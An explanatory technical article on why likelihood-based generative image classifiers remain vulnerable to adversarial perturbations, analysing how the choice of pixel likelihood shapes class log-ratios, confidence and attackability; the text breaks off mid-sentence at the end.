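# Adversarial Vulnerability of Likelihood-Based Generative Classifiers and the Role of Pixel Likelihoods

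## What is a generative classifier, and why was it expected to resist attack?

A generative classifier labels an input by computing $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of input $x$ given class $y$, for each possible class. To tell cats from dogs, it uses one probability model of cat pictures and another of dog pictures, evaluates a new picture under both, and picks the label whose model gives the picture a higher probability. Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means they directly model $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the class given the image, without modeling what images look like.

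The generative approach dates back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. Naive Bayes, which treats pixels as independent of one another within a class, is another example. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) attribute the approach's long decline to weak generative models and its return to strong ones.

Generative classifiers are appealing for security because discriminative networks can mislabel an image after a change too small to see, a weakness known since 2013. The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge neural networks to be far less robust than human vision. Several groups hoped that generative classifiers would do better. Some did on handwritten digits, but Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations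 of Conditional Generative Models*, found that the robustness of theirs broke down completely on small natural photographs.

### From likelihoods to a label

Bayes' rule turns the class models into a prediction:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prior, meaning how common class $y$ is overall. Since any positive number equals the exponential of its logarithm, the same rule reads

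$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp[\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)]}{\sum_{y'}\exp[\log p(x\mid y')+\log p(y')]}$$

which is the softmax function applied to $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$. Discriminative networks usually end in a softmax too. So, as Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, point out, many existing attacks run on a generative classifier directly. What differs is the meaning of the numbers that go in. In a discriminative network they are just scores. Here each one is the log-probability of the image and the label together.

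With two equally common classes $a$ and $b$, the formula shrinks to $p(a\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L=\log p(x\mid a)-\log p(x\mid b)$ is the class log-ratio. Natural logarithms give $L$ in units called nats. At $L=0$ the classifier is at 50%. One nat gives 73%, two give 88%, and five give 99.3%. (Five nats means that the image is about 148 times as probable under $a$ as under $b$.) More classes raise the bar only a little. According to Fetaya and colleagues, a lead of $\log C+\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$ over every rival is enough for a probability of at least $1-\delta$ among $C$ classes. For ten classes and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, that comes to 13.8 nats. (The paper has "about 6", which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.)

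The probability assigned to each class depends only on the gap between the log-likelihoods. Log-likelihoods of −10 and −15 nats give the more likely class a probability of 99.3%, and so do −6,430 and −6,435. Realistic magnitudes for small colour images are in the thousands, because the log-likelihood adds up a contribution from every pixel value. The label therefore depends on a difference that is tiny relative to the log-likelihoods themselves.

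### Four kinds of image model

Any model that yields $p(x\mid y)$, or something close to it, can serve. Four families matter here.

A variational autoencoder describes an image through a short list of hidden numbers, the code $z$. A decoder network turns a code and a class label into a probability distribution over the value of each pixel. That distribution is the pixel likelihood, and its form turns out to matter a great deal. The true $p(x\mid y)$ requires an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable, so a second network, the encoder, proposes plausible codes $q(z\mid x,y)$. Training then maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

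$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x\mid z,y)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big)$$

The expectation is higher when the decoder can rebuild the image from the codes, and the KL term lowers the estimate when the codes would be unusual for the class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma make the estimate more accurate by drawing ten codes per class and averaging their weighted probabilities. It is still an estimate, and a 5-nat difference in its error between two classes can by itself decide the label.

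A normalizing flow passes the image through a chain of invertible functions to get a point $z$ that follows a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact likelihood, $\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(z\mid y)+\sum_i\log|\det J_i|$, where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the $i$-th function. In the basic design that Fetaya and colleagues describe, each class has its own Gaussian over $z$ and all classes share the same functions. The determinants therefore cancel when two classes are compared, and the log-ratio depends only on the position of $z$ relative to the class Gaussians.

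An autoregressive model predicts an image one pixel value at a time, row by row, using the values that came before, so $p(x\mid y)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)$. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these factors and can be computed exactly. PixelCNN is the standard example. One version outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible pixel values, and its successor, PixelCNN++, outputs a mixture of smooth bell-shaped curves.

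A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image with random noise $\epsilon$ at a random strength $t$ to make $x_t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. A single pass through the network doesn't give an exact likelihood, so a diffusion classifier approximates $\log p(x\mid y)$, up to scaling and a constant, as $-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\|^2$. For each class, it predicts the noise in many noisy copies of the image, then picks the class with the lowest average error. The formula comes from a lower bound like the ELBO, but the usual training reweights the noise levels, so the result need not be a true bound.

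Researchers compare such models in bits per dimension, $-\log p(x)/(d\log 2)$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Lower is better, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values would score 8. The usual test set of natural images is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d=3{,}072$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a PixelCNN that scored 3.02 on CIFAR-10, or about 6,430 nats per image. A 5-nat gap between classes is decisive, but it equals only 0.0023 bits per dimension. Published scores usually stop at two decimals, so a good score is almost no evidence that a model separates the classes.

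### Adversarial examples and budgets

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one but that the classifier labels differently. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

A norm measures how close an altered image is to the original, and the perturbation budget is the largest change allowed under that norm. L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity change of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Budgets under different norms are hard to compare. For example, changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74, more than thirteen times the L2 budget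 of 33/255 that Fetaya and colleagues set for their CIFAR-10 models.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so in practice researchers measure the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks they run. Salvatore and colleagues stress that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. Their standard discriminative network labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

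### How attackers search

An attacker with full access to the model can use its gradients to decide how to change an image. Projected gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step that increases the loss, projects the image back inside the perturbation budget, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces the desired label, by minimizing the squared L2 length of the change plus a penalty for failing to reach that label. Against a generative classifier, all three attacks try to change the sign of the class log-ratio.

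An attacker who can read the model's scores can estimate its gradients when they are missing or useless. SPSA, the method Uesato and colleagues favour, nudges all pixel values at once, each randomly up or down, then repeats this with every direction reversed and uses the difference in score to estimate a slope. Averaging many such estimates gives a usable direction.

Some attacks need only the model's final label. The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from an image the model already misclassifies, often pure noise, and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. Even with thousands of dimensions to search, it found slightly smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

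Transfer attacks need little access to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial images that fool it, and sends those images to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a substitute trained with 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. The hosted model mislabelled 96.19% of the transferred images, though the perturbation budget was large, at 0.3.

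If the system also has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector from those who know it fully. An aware attacker adds a term to the objective to find images that are both mislabelled and accepted by the detector. In the version that Fetaya and colleagues used with the Carlini–Wagner attack, this term is zero when the image passes the likelihood threshold and grows as the image's likelihood falls further below it.

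### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An attack that follows a model's gradients can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful, because the gradients are missing, random or close to zero. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

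One of the seven was PixelDefend, which uses a PixelCNN to move an image towards a more probable one before an ordinary network classifies it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by replacing the unusable gradient with an approximate one.

Generative classifiers deserve particular suspicion here. Variational autoencoders and diffusion classifiers often draw random numbers while they classify, which makes any single gradient noisy, and some methods run a long optimization for each image, through which gradients can vanish. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

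- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model beat attacks with it.
- Unlimited changes still fail to fool the model every time.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Passing every check on this list is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes the test even though its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

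Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, has the best record of any defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, depend on it. Generative classifiers were attractive partly because they might be robust without it.

### The argument for robustness

A discriminative network can lower its training loss by using any cue that separates the classes, however faint, and ignoring the rest of the image. A generative model has to assign a probability to the whole image. Fetaya and colleagues give this as a reason to think generative models are harder to fool, since such models cannot discard any information in the input.

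There is decent evidence that the difference in training matters. On Waterbirds, a bird classification test with misleading backgrounds, Li, Kumar and Pathak measured 79.4% accuracy on the hardest group for a diffusion classifier, against 32.2% for a discriminative network with standard training. But the test did not include adversarial attacks. The same paper cites earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to shifts of this kind, and robustness to these shifts may not carry over to attacks either.

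This step also assumes, without justification, that a model of the whole image will classify by the parts that matter. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) observes that $p(x\mid y)$ may contain a lot of structure with little effect on the label. Anything to which the class models assign equal likelihood cancels from the log-ratio. What remains may reflect the shape of the animal or how two models happened to fit a patch of sky. Since every pixel value contributes to the sum, an attacker can also gain a little from each. A change of 10 nats spread over 3,072 values takes about 0.003 nats per value.

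Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers picture that part as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial examples lie close to this surface but not on it, in a region where the classifier had no training data.

Early evidence was encouraging. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to compute the likelihood of images attacked to fool a separate discriminative network. Even with perturbations limited to 8/255, the attacked images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than clean ones. But random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood without reducing accuracy as much, so low likelihood can't be the whole reason the network fails.

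Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a cleaner test on computer-generated letters, whose manifold they knew exactly. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. But they also found adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the settings that generate a letter. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a similar attack on synthetic points that lie on a sphere, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. Ordinary attacks therefore tend to leave the manifold, as the conjecture says, but an attacker can also succeed by staying on it. *When adversarial examples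 are excusable* (2022) adds that defences built on the conjecture have a poor record.

Even if attacked images do leave the manifold, a generative classifier needs more than Bayes' rule to benefit, because dividing by $p(x)$ removes the information about whether the image is plausible at all. An image that is very improbable under both class models still gets a label with 99% confidence if its log-likelihood is 5 nats higher under one of them. A likelihood detector therefore rejects any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. This takes no extra computation, since the classifier has already computed $p(x)$ as the denominator in Bayes' rule. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma set the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations from the training average, and also propose a stricter rule that checks $\log p(x,y)$ for the predicted label. Song and colleagues rank the input among the training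 images by likelihood and convert the rank to a p-value.

A likelihood detector can work very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Uesato and colleagues set a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension for their PixelCNN, which wrongly rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of attacks on a separate classifier. When they added the likelihood to the attacker's objective, the detector caught none of the attacks, and the attacked images were on the whole more probable than the originals. The threshold has to be loose because natural images differ so much. The gap between the average of 3.02 bits per dimension and the threshold is about 3,500 nats, while a change of five or ten nats can flip a label.

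Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reply, in effect, that a separate detector is the wrong design. In a generative classifier, the same model does both the classifying and the detecting. Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture until the model labels it a dog. To pass the stricter rule, the altered picture must have a normal likelihood as a dog. If the model is accurate, the picture must then really resemble a dog, and a small change could achieve that only if the original was already ambiguous.

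This is the best version of the argument, and it's valid if the model is accurate and the image is unambiguous. But maximum-likelihood training rewards accuracy on average over real images, while the argument depends on accuracy at the particular altered image that an attacker picked because the model is wrong there. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) considered reliably low likelihoods on adversarial inputs unachievable with the density models of its time, and Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which even a nearly perfect model fails to assign them.

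## How does the choice of pixel distribution affect the classifier's confidence?

The log-likelihood of an image is a sum over its pixel values, and the pixel likelihood sets the size of each term. Suppose a model predicts a brightness of 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the actual value is 136. That error lowers the log-likelihood by 0.0005 nats under one common pixel likelihood and by 32 nats under another. A difference of five nats between two classes is enough for 99% confidence, so much of a classifier's confidence comes from the choice of pixel likelihood.

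### The usual choices

In what follows, $x$ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, $\mu$ is the value the network predicts, and $s$ is the scale. The Gaussian assigns

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2}-\log s-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

With a fixed scale, only the squared error in the Gaussian log-likelihood varies. Conversely, Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) point out in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that minimizing plain squared error in effect means choosing a Gaussian with $s=1$. The effect of that choice depends on the units. An error of 8 levels lowers the log-likelihood by 0.0005 nats if brightness runs from 0 to 1, where a scale of 1 covers the whole range, but by 32 nats if brightness runs from 0 to 255.

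Fixed-scale Gaussians are common in generative classifiers. Li and colleagues train theirs with a squared-error loss. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) uses a fixed scale in its classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. Other models learn the scale. Rybkin and colleagues recommend a single learned scale for all pixels, whose best value is the root-mean-square error. They found that having a network output a separate scale for every pixel value performed worse and was prone to numerical instability.

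The Laplace distribution replaces the squared error with the absolute error:

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{|x-\mu|}{s}-\log 2s$$

*LaDDer* (2020), a variational autoencoder, uses a Laplace distribution with a learned scale, on the grounds that absolute error suits images better than squared error. Gaussian and Laplace distributions both put some probability on impossible brightnesses, below black or above white. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced the image generator DALL-E, avoids this by applying a Laplace distribution to $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, where $x$ is the brightness on a scale between 0 and 1.

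The Bernoulli distribution is for pixels that are either black or white. With $x$ between 0 and 1 and a network output $\lambda$, its formula is

$$\log \tilde p(x)=x\log\lambda+(1-x)\log(1-\lambda)$$

Variational autoencoders for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, commonly use the Bernoulli likelihood even though many of the pixels are grey. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, show that this is an error because the probabilities don't integrate to 1 over grey values. Their continuous Bernoulli adds the missing term $\log C(\lambda)$ to the log-likelihood, where $C(\lambda)=\frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}{1-2\lambda}$, or 2 at $\lambda=0.5$. The correction improved the ELBO on MNIST by 300 nats. It is largest for pixels that are nearly black or nearly white.

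A 256-way categorical distribution makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution over pixel values. The network outputs a score $h_k$ for each possible value $k$, and $\log p(x=k)=h_k-\log\sum_j e^{h_j}$. The original PixelCNN uses this distribution for photographs. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) chose it because it can have any number of peaks, was easy to learn and performed better than a continuous distribution. More recently, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* to train Transformers of up to 449 million parameters to predict pixels. The drawback, as Maat and Bloem (2026) note in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters*, is that the categorical distribution ignores the order of the values, so the network has to learn from data that 127 is next to 128.

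### The discretized logistic mixture

PixelCNN++ builds the order in. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, assume that each pixel has a hidden continuous brightness, which the camera or file format rounds to the nearest whole number. The hidden brightness follows a mixture of $K$ logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The probability of a whole number $x$ is then the area under the mixture between $x-0.5$ and $x+0.5$:

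$$P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\left[S\!\left(\frac{x+0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)-S\!\left(\frac{x-0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)\right],\qquad S(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Each component has its own weight $\pi_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and scale $s_i$, and about five components are enough. The logistic is convenient because the area under it has a simple closed form. According to *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020), an earlier autoencoder used a single logistic for the same reason.

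For $x=0$ the lower limit becomes $-\infty$, and for $x=255$ the upper limit becomes $+\infty$, so the end bins collect all the probability that the curve would otherwise put on impossible brightnesses. With a single component centred on the true value and a scale of half a level, the correct bin gets 46% of the probability in the middle of the range and 73% at 0 or 255. The extra probability at the ends suits real photographs, since pure white is much more frequent in CIFAR-10 than the values just below it. The last denoising step in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses a discretized Gaussian with the same end bins.

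Modelling the rounding of pixel values has a measurable benefit. When Salimans and colleagues retrained their model with a continuous mixture, adding random noise to the pixels instead of modelling the rounding, the score on CIFAR-10 worsened from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension. The difference is about 400 nats per image, although the 3.11 is only a bound. They also tried a 256-way categorical output, which was more flexible but trained more slowly. Variational autoencoders for colour images often use the logistic mixture too. In *FissionVAE* (2024), switching from a Gaussian to the logistic mixture lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 109 to 85.

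### Student-t

The Student-t distribution has much heavier tails. Apart from terms that do not depend on $x$, its log-probability is

$$\log p(x)=-\log s-\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)+\text{const}$$

where $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. At $\nu=1$ this is the Cauchy distribution, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches a Gaussian. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*, adopted it because training with a Gaussian kept breaking down: when the learned scale was almost zero, even a small error produced an enormous loss. They tested it on tables of at most 36 measurements rather than on photographs. *$t^3$-Variational Autoencoder* (2023) extends the idea to the encoder and the prior, and does include images.

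There is also direct evidence that heavy-tailed distributions fit photographs well. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, trained autoencoders on photographs of faces, with a learned scale for each pixel value. The ELBO was 8,662 with a Gaussian and 10,177 with a Student-t (higher is better). This result concerns density and doesn't show that a classifier built on such a model would be harder to attack.

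### One pixel and two classes

Now let class $a$ predict $\mu_a$ and class $b$ predict $\mu_b$, with the same scale. Write $\Delta=\mu_a-\mu_b$, and $\ell(x)$ for the part of the class log-ratio that comes from this pixel value. For the Gaussian, the terms in $x^2$ cancel and leave

$$\ell(x)=\frac{(x-\mu_b)^2-(x-\mu_a)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{\Delta}{s^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_a+\mu_b}{2}\right)$$

This is a straight line with slope $\Delta/s^2$. It crosses zero halfway between the two predictions and has no upper limit. A value far from both predictions fits neither class, yet it counts as overwhelming evidence for the class whose prediction is slightly closer.

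For the other distributions it helps to define the influence $\psi(r)$ as the rate at which the log-probability falls as the residual $r=x-\mu$ grows. Moving the prediction from $\mu_b$ to $\mu_a$ changes the log-probability by the accumulated influence:

$$\ell(x)=\int_{\mu_b}^{\mu_a}\psi(x-m)\,dm$$

So $\ell$ is $\Delta$ times the average influence between the two predictions, and any cap on the influence caps $\ell$ too. The four influences are:

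- Gaussian: $r/s^2$, which grows forever.
- Laplace: $+1/s$ or $-1/s$, depending on the sign of $r$.
- Logistic: $\frac{1}{s}\tanh\frac{r}{2s}$, which approaches $\pm1/s$.
- Student-t: $\frac{(\nu+1)r}{\nu s^2+r^2}$, which rises, peaks at $r=s\sqrt\nu$, and falls back towards zero.

For the Laplace and the logistic, $\ell$ therefore never exceeds $|\Delta|/s$ in size. Discretizing the logistic doesn't change this, because the influence of a bin is an average of the influence inside it, and that covers the end bins as well. For the Student-t the log-ratio is

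$$\ell(x)=\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\frac{\nu s^2+(x-\mu_b)^2}{\nu s^2+(x-\mu_a)^2}$$

When a pixel value is far from both classes' predictions, the fraction approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0. A value that fits neither class then provides almost no evidence about which one is right, which is surely how a sensible classifier should treat it.

These differences are in the tails. Barron observes that, throughout his family of smooth losses, the influence of a small residual is roughly proportional to the residual. Near the centre, the Student-t log-ratio is slightly steeper than the Gaussian's, with a slope of $(1+1/\nu)\,\Delta/s^2$. The Laplace is less smooth, and its log-ratio changes only between the two predictions, at $2/s$ nats per level. A heavy-tailed likelihood therefore limits what an attacker can gain from a large error but gives little or no protection against a small one.

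The Bernoulli has no separate scale parameter. Its log-ratio is also linear in $x$, with slope $\log\frac{\lambda_a}{1-\lambda_a}-\log\frac{\lambda_b}{1-\lambda_b}$. Because $x$ stays between 0 and 1, the log-ratio is bounded for any fixed pair of outputs, but the slope can grow without limit as one of them approaches 0 or 1. The constant $C(\lambda)$ doesn't change the slope, but it can shift the whole line substantially. For a black pixel where class $a$ outputs 0.01 and class $b$ outputs 0.001, the formula without the constant gives 0.009 nats in favour of $b$, while the correct formula, which includes it, gives 0.40. Over a hundred such pixels, the total would be 40 nats instead of about 1.

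For the categorical distribution, $\ell(x)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between two entries in a table. Neighbouring entries need not be similar, so a change of one brightness level can in principle change $\ell(x)$ by any amount.

The end bins can also make the log-ratio between classes change sharply when a pixel's brightness changes imperceptibly. Suppose both classes predict black, with logistic centres at −1 and −2 and a scale of half a level. At $x=0$, both give nearly all their probability to the correct value, and the log-ratio is −0.04. At $x=1$, it is 1.95, an increase of about two nats from a one-level change in brightness.

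### When the scales differ

Many models predict the scale along with the value, and then two classes can disagree about both. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) separates the two influences on PixelCNN++ likelihoods: an accurate prediction raises the likelihood, and so does a small scale around a correct prediction. With unequal Gaussian scales the squares no longer cancel:

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{s_b}{s_a}+\frac{(x-\mu_b)^2}{2s_b^2}-\frac{(x-\mu_a)^2}{2s_a^2}$$

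When a pixel is far from both classes' predictions, the Gaussian log-ratio grows with the square of the distance and favours the class with the larger scale, whose prediction is less certain. The Laplace and logistic log-ratios grow linearly with distance, with a slope of $1/s_b-1/s_a$. The Student-t log-ratio levels off at $\nu\log(s_a/s_b)$ if both classes have the same $\nu$, and otherwise keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The classes can have different $\nu$ in the model of Takahashi and colleagues, where the network also outputs $\nu$.

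The table gives both cases with worked values in nats. For equal scales, the classes predict 130 and 128 with a scale of 2, and the distance runs upwards from the midpoint. For unequal scales, both predict 128, with a scale of 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. The Student-t has $\nu=3$. (The same $s$ doesn't mean quite the same width in each family, so the growth within a row matters more than small differences between rows.)

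| Pixel likelihood | Equal scales, far out | 8 levels away | 40 levels away | Unequal scales, far out | 8 levels away | 40 levels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | grows linearly | 4.0 | 20.0 | grows quadratically | −23.3 | −599 |
| Laplace | constant at $\Delta/s$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | grows linearly | −3.3 | −19.3 |
| Logistic | levels off at $\Delta/s$ | 0.96 | 1.0 | grows linearly | −3.3 | −19.3 |
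| Student-t | returns to zero | 0.84 | 0.20 | levels off | −1.8 | −2.1 |

The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels. With unequal Gaussian scales, changing a single pixel value by that much can outweigh a great deal of evidence for the correct class.

A mixture of logistics behaves like its widest component once $x$ is far from every centre. If the widest components of the two classes have the same scale, the log-ratio levels off at a value that also depends on the weights of those components. For example, if the widest component has a weight of one in a million in one class and one in two in the other, the first class's log-likelihood is about 13 nats lower for a pixel far from every centre.

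Normalizing flows have no pixel likelihood, but the same algebra applies to the coordinates of $z$. Fetaya and colleagues let the class Gaussians differ in scale as well as mean, so the log-ratio between classes is quadratic. The squared errors of a diffusion classifier correspond to fixed-scale Gaussians.

### From one pixel to 3,072

The class log-ratio of an image is the sum of the pixel terms plus, in a variational autoencoder, any difference between the classes in the KL term. Small pixel terms can therefore add up to high confidence. For example, if two classes' predictions differ by only $\Delta=0.2$ brightness levels everywhere in a CIFAR-10 image, and both use a Gaussian with scale $s=2$ levels, each pixel value in an image from class $a$ contributes $\Delta^2/2s^2=0.005$ nats on average. Over the image's 3,072 values, this totals 15.4 nats, which gives a softmax confidence of 99.99998%.

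The slope is $0.2/4=0.05$ nats per level, so an attacker can bring the log-ratio back to zero by moving 308 well-chosen values, a tenth of the image, by one level each in the right direction. Moving every value by one level shifts the log-ratio by 154 nats, and using the full budget of 8 levels shifts it by 1,229.

Laplace likelihoods bound how much each value can shift the log-ratio. If the same two classes use them with a scale of 2, and the residuals follow that distribution, the clean image again yields about 15 nats. Moving every value by one level shifts the log-ratio by an average of 126 nats, not much less than in the Gaussian case. At 8 levels the shift is 316 nats, about a quarter of the Gaussian figure, and a larger budget would add almost nothing. The 8-level shift is still about twenty times what an attacker needs to cancel the clean image's evidence. Capping each term gives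 weak protection because there are thousands of terms and the clean image provides so little evidence per pixel.

The problem arises partly because a typical decoder treats pixel values as independent given the code. If a shadow makes a hundred neighbouring pixels slightly too dark, the model counts that one shadow as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Autoregressive models do better here because they adjust each prediction for the earlier errors.

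If every pixel and class shares one Gaussian scale, the sign of the total log-ratio is the sign of $\sum_i\Delta_i(x_i-m_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two predictions and $m_i$ is their midpoint. A smaller scale therefore makes the classifier more confident but doesn't move the boundary between the classes. If the scale varies from pixel to pixel, each term has a weight of $1/s_i^2$, so the scale also affects which pixels matter most. For the same difference between the predictions, a pixel value with a scale of half a level counts a hundred times as much as one with a scale of 5 levels. Learned scales tend to shrink in flat areas of an image, which gives those areas much more weight in the classification.

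### Dividing by a constant

Extreme confidence is easy to remove by dividing every log-likelihood by the same constant $T > 1$. With equal priors, the log-ratio becomes $L/T$, and the predicted class stays the same because the largest log-likelihood is still the largest. In the example above, $T=10$ reduces the log-ratio from 15.4 nats to 1.54 and the confidence to 82%.

This is temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, analyse it in terms of the inverse temperature $\beta=1/T$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all classes become equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of the top-scoring class approaches one. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes a prediction.

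Schott and colleagues apply it in ABS. They multiply all class scores by a constant, which they choose to minimize the classification loss, and then add the same small number to each exponentiated score:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the score of the whole image under class $y$. The offset $\eta$ also preserves the order of the classes. It is meant for images that look like no digit. For these images, every exponential is tiny compared with $\eta$, so the output approaches equal probabilities instead of a confident guess.

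The constant must be the same for all classes and multiply every term, or it can change the predictions. In a version of ABS for black-and-white inputs, each class has its own multiplier, between 0.96 and 1.06, which Schott and colleagues fitted in order to change some predictions. A multiplier of 1.01 lowers a log-likelihood of −500 by 5 nats. Predictions can also change if the priors are unequal and only the likelihoods are scaled. Averaging the squared error over pixels without scaling the KL term causes a similar problem, because it changes the balance between the two. Rybkin and colleagues note that common implementations average these losses where the ELBO requires sums.

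Since the predictions don't change, neither does the smallest perturbation that flips a label. A classifier whose confidence drops from 99.99998% to 82% is exactly as fragile as before. However, its measured robustness can change. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a log-ratio above about 17 nats makes the computed probability exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual classification loss exactly 0. An attack that follows this gradient fails, which is a simple form of gradient masking. Dividing the log-ratio by a suitable constant restores the gradient, and so does attacking the log-ratio directly.

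### Less probable or mislabelled?

A perturbation $\delta$ can make an image less probable under every class, and it can change how the classes compare. Only the comparison affects the label. For a Gaussian with a shared scale, and writing $r_y$ for the list of residuals under class $y$, the two effects separate cleanly:

$$\log p(x+\delta\mid y)-\log p(x\mid y)=-\frac{r_y\cdot\delta}{s^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

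The last term is the same for all classes and cancels from the log-ratio, which changes by $\Delta\cdot\delta/s^2$.

In the running example, random noise that moves every value up or down by one level lowers the log-likelihood by about 384 nats under both classes, but typically changes the log-ratio by less than 3. The noise therefore makes the image easier for a likelihood detector to flag, but almost never changes the label. If an attacker instead chooses the direction of each one-level step to favour class $b$, the log-likelihood still falls by about 384 nats under $a$, but by only 230 under $b$. The log-ratio goes from +15 to −138, and the label almost certainly flips. The detector's score in effect follows the more likely class, so it drops by about 246 nats, which makes the attack less conspicuous than random noise of the same size.

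An attacker who knows about the detector can hide even that. Moving each value 10% closer to what the model predicts, about a fifth of a level on average, raises the log-likelihood by around 290 nats under both classes, which makes the perturbed image more likely than the original. This is a simple explanation of how attacked images can be more probable than clean ones, as they were against the PixelCNN detector of Uesato and colleagues.

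A wrong label on its own is also hard to detect from the likelihood. When Fetaya and colleagues scored test images under the most likely wrong class instead of the correct one, the likelihood changed by much less than it varies between images.

### Predictions also move

All of these calculations hold the model's predictions fixed while the attacker changes the pixels. In a real network the predictions depend on the pixels too. If $L$ is the log-ratio of the whole image, its response to one pixel value is

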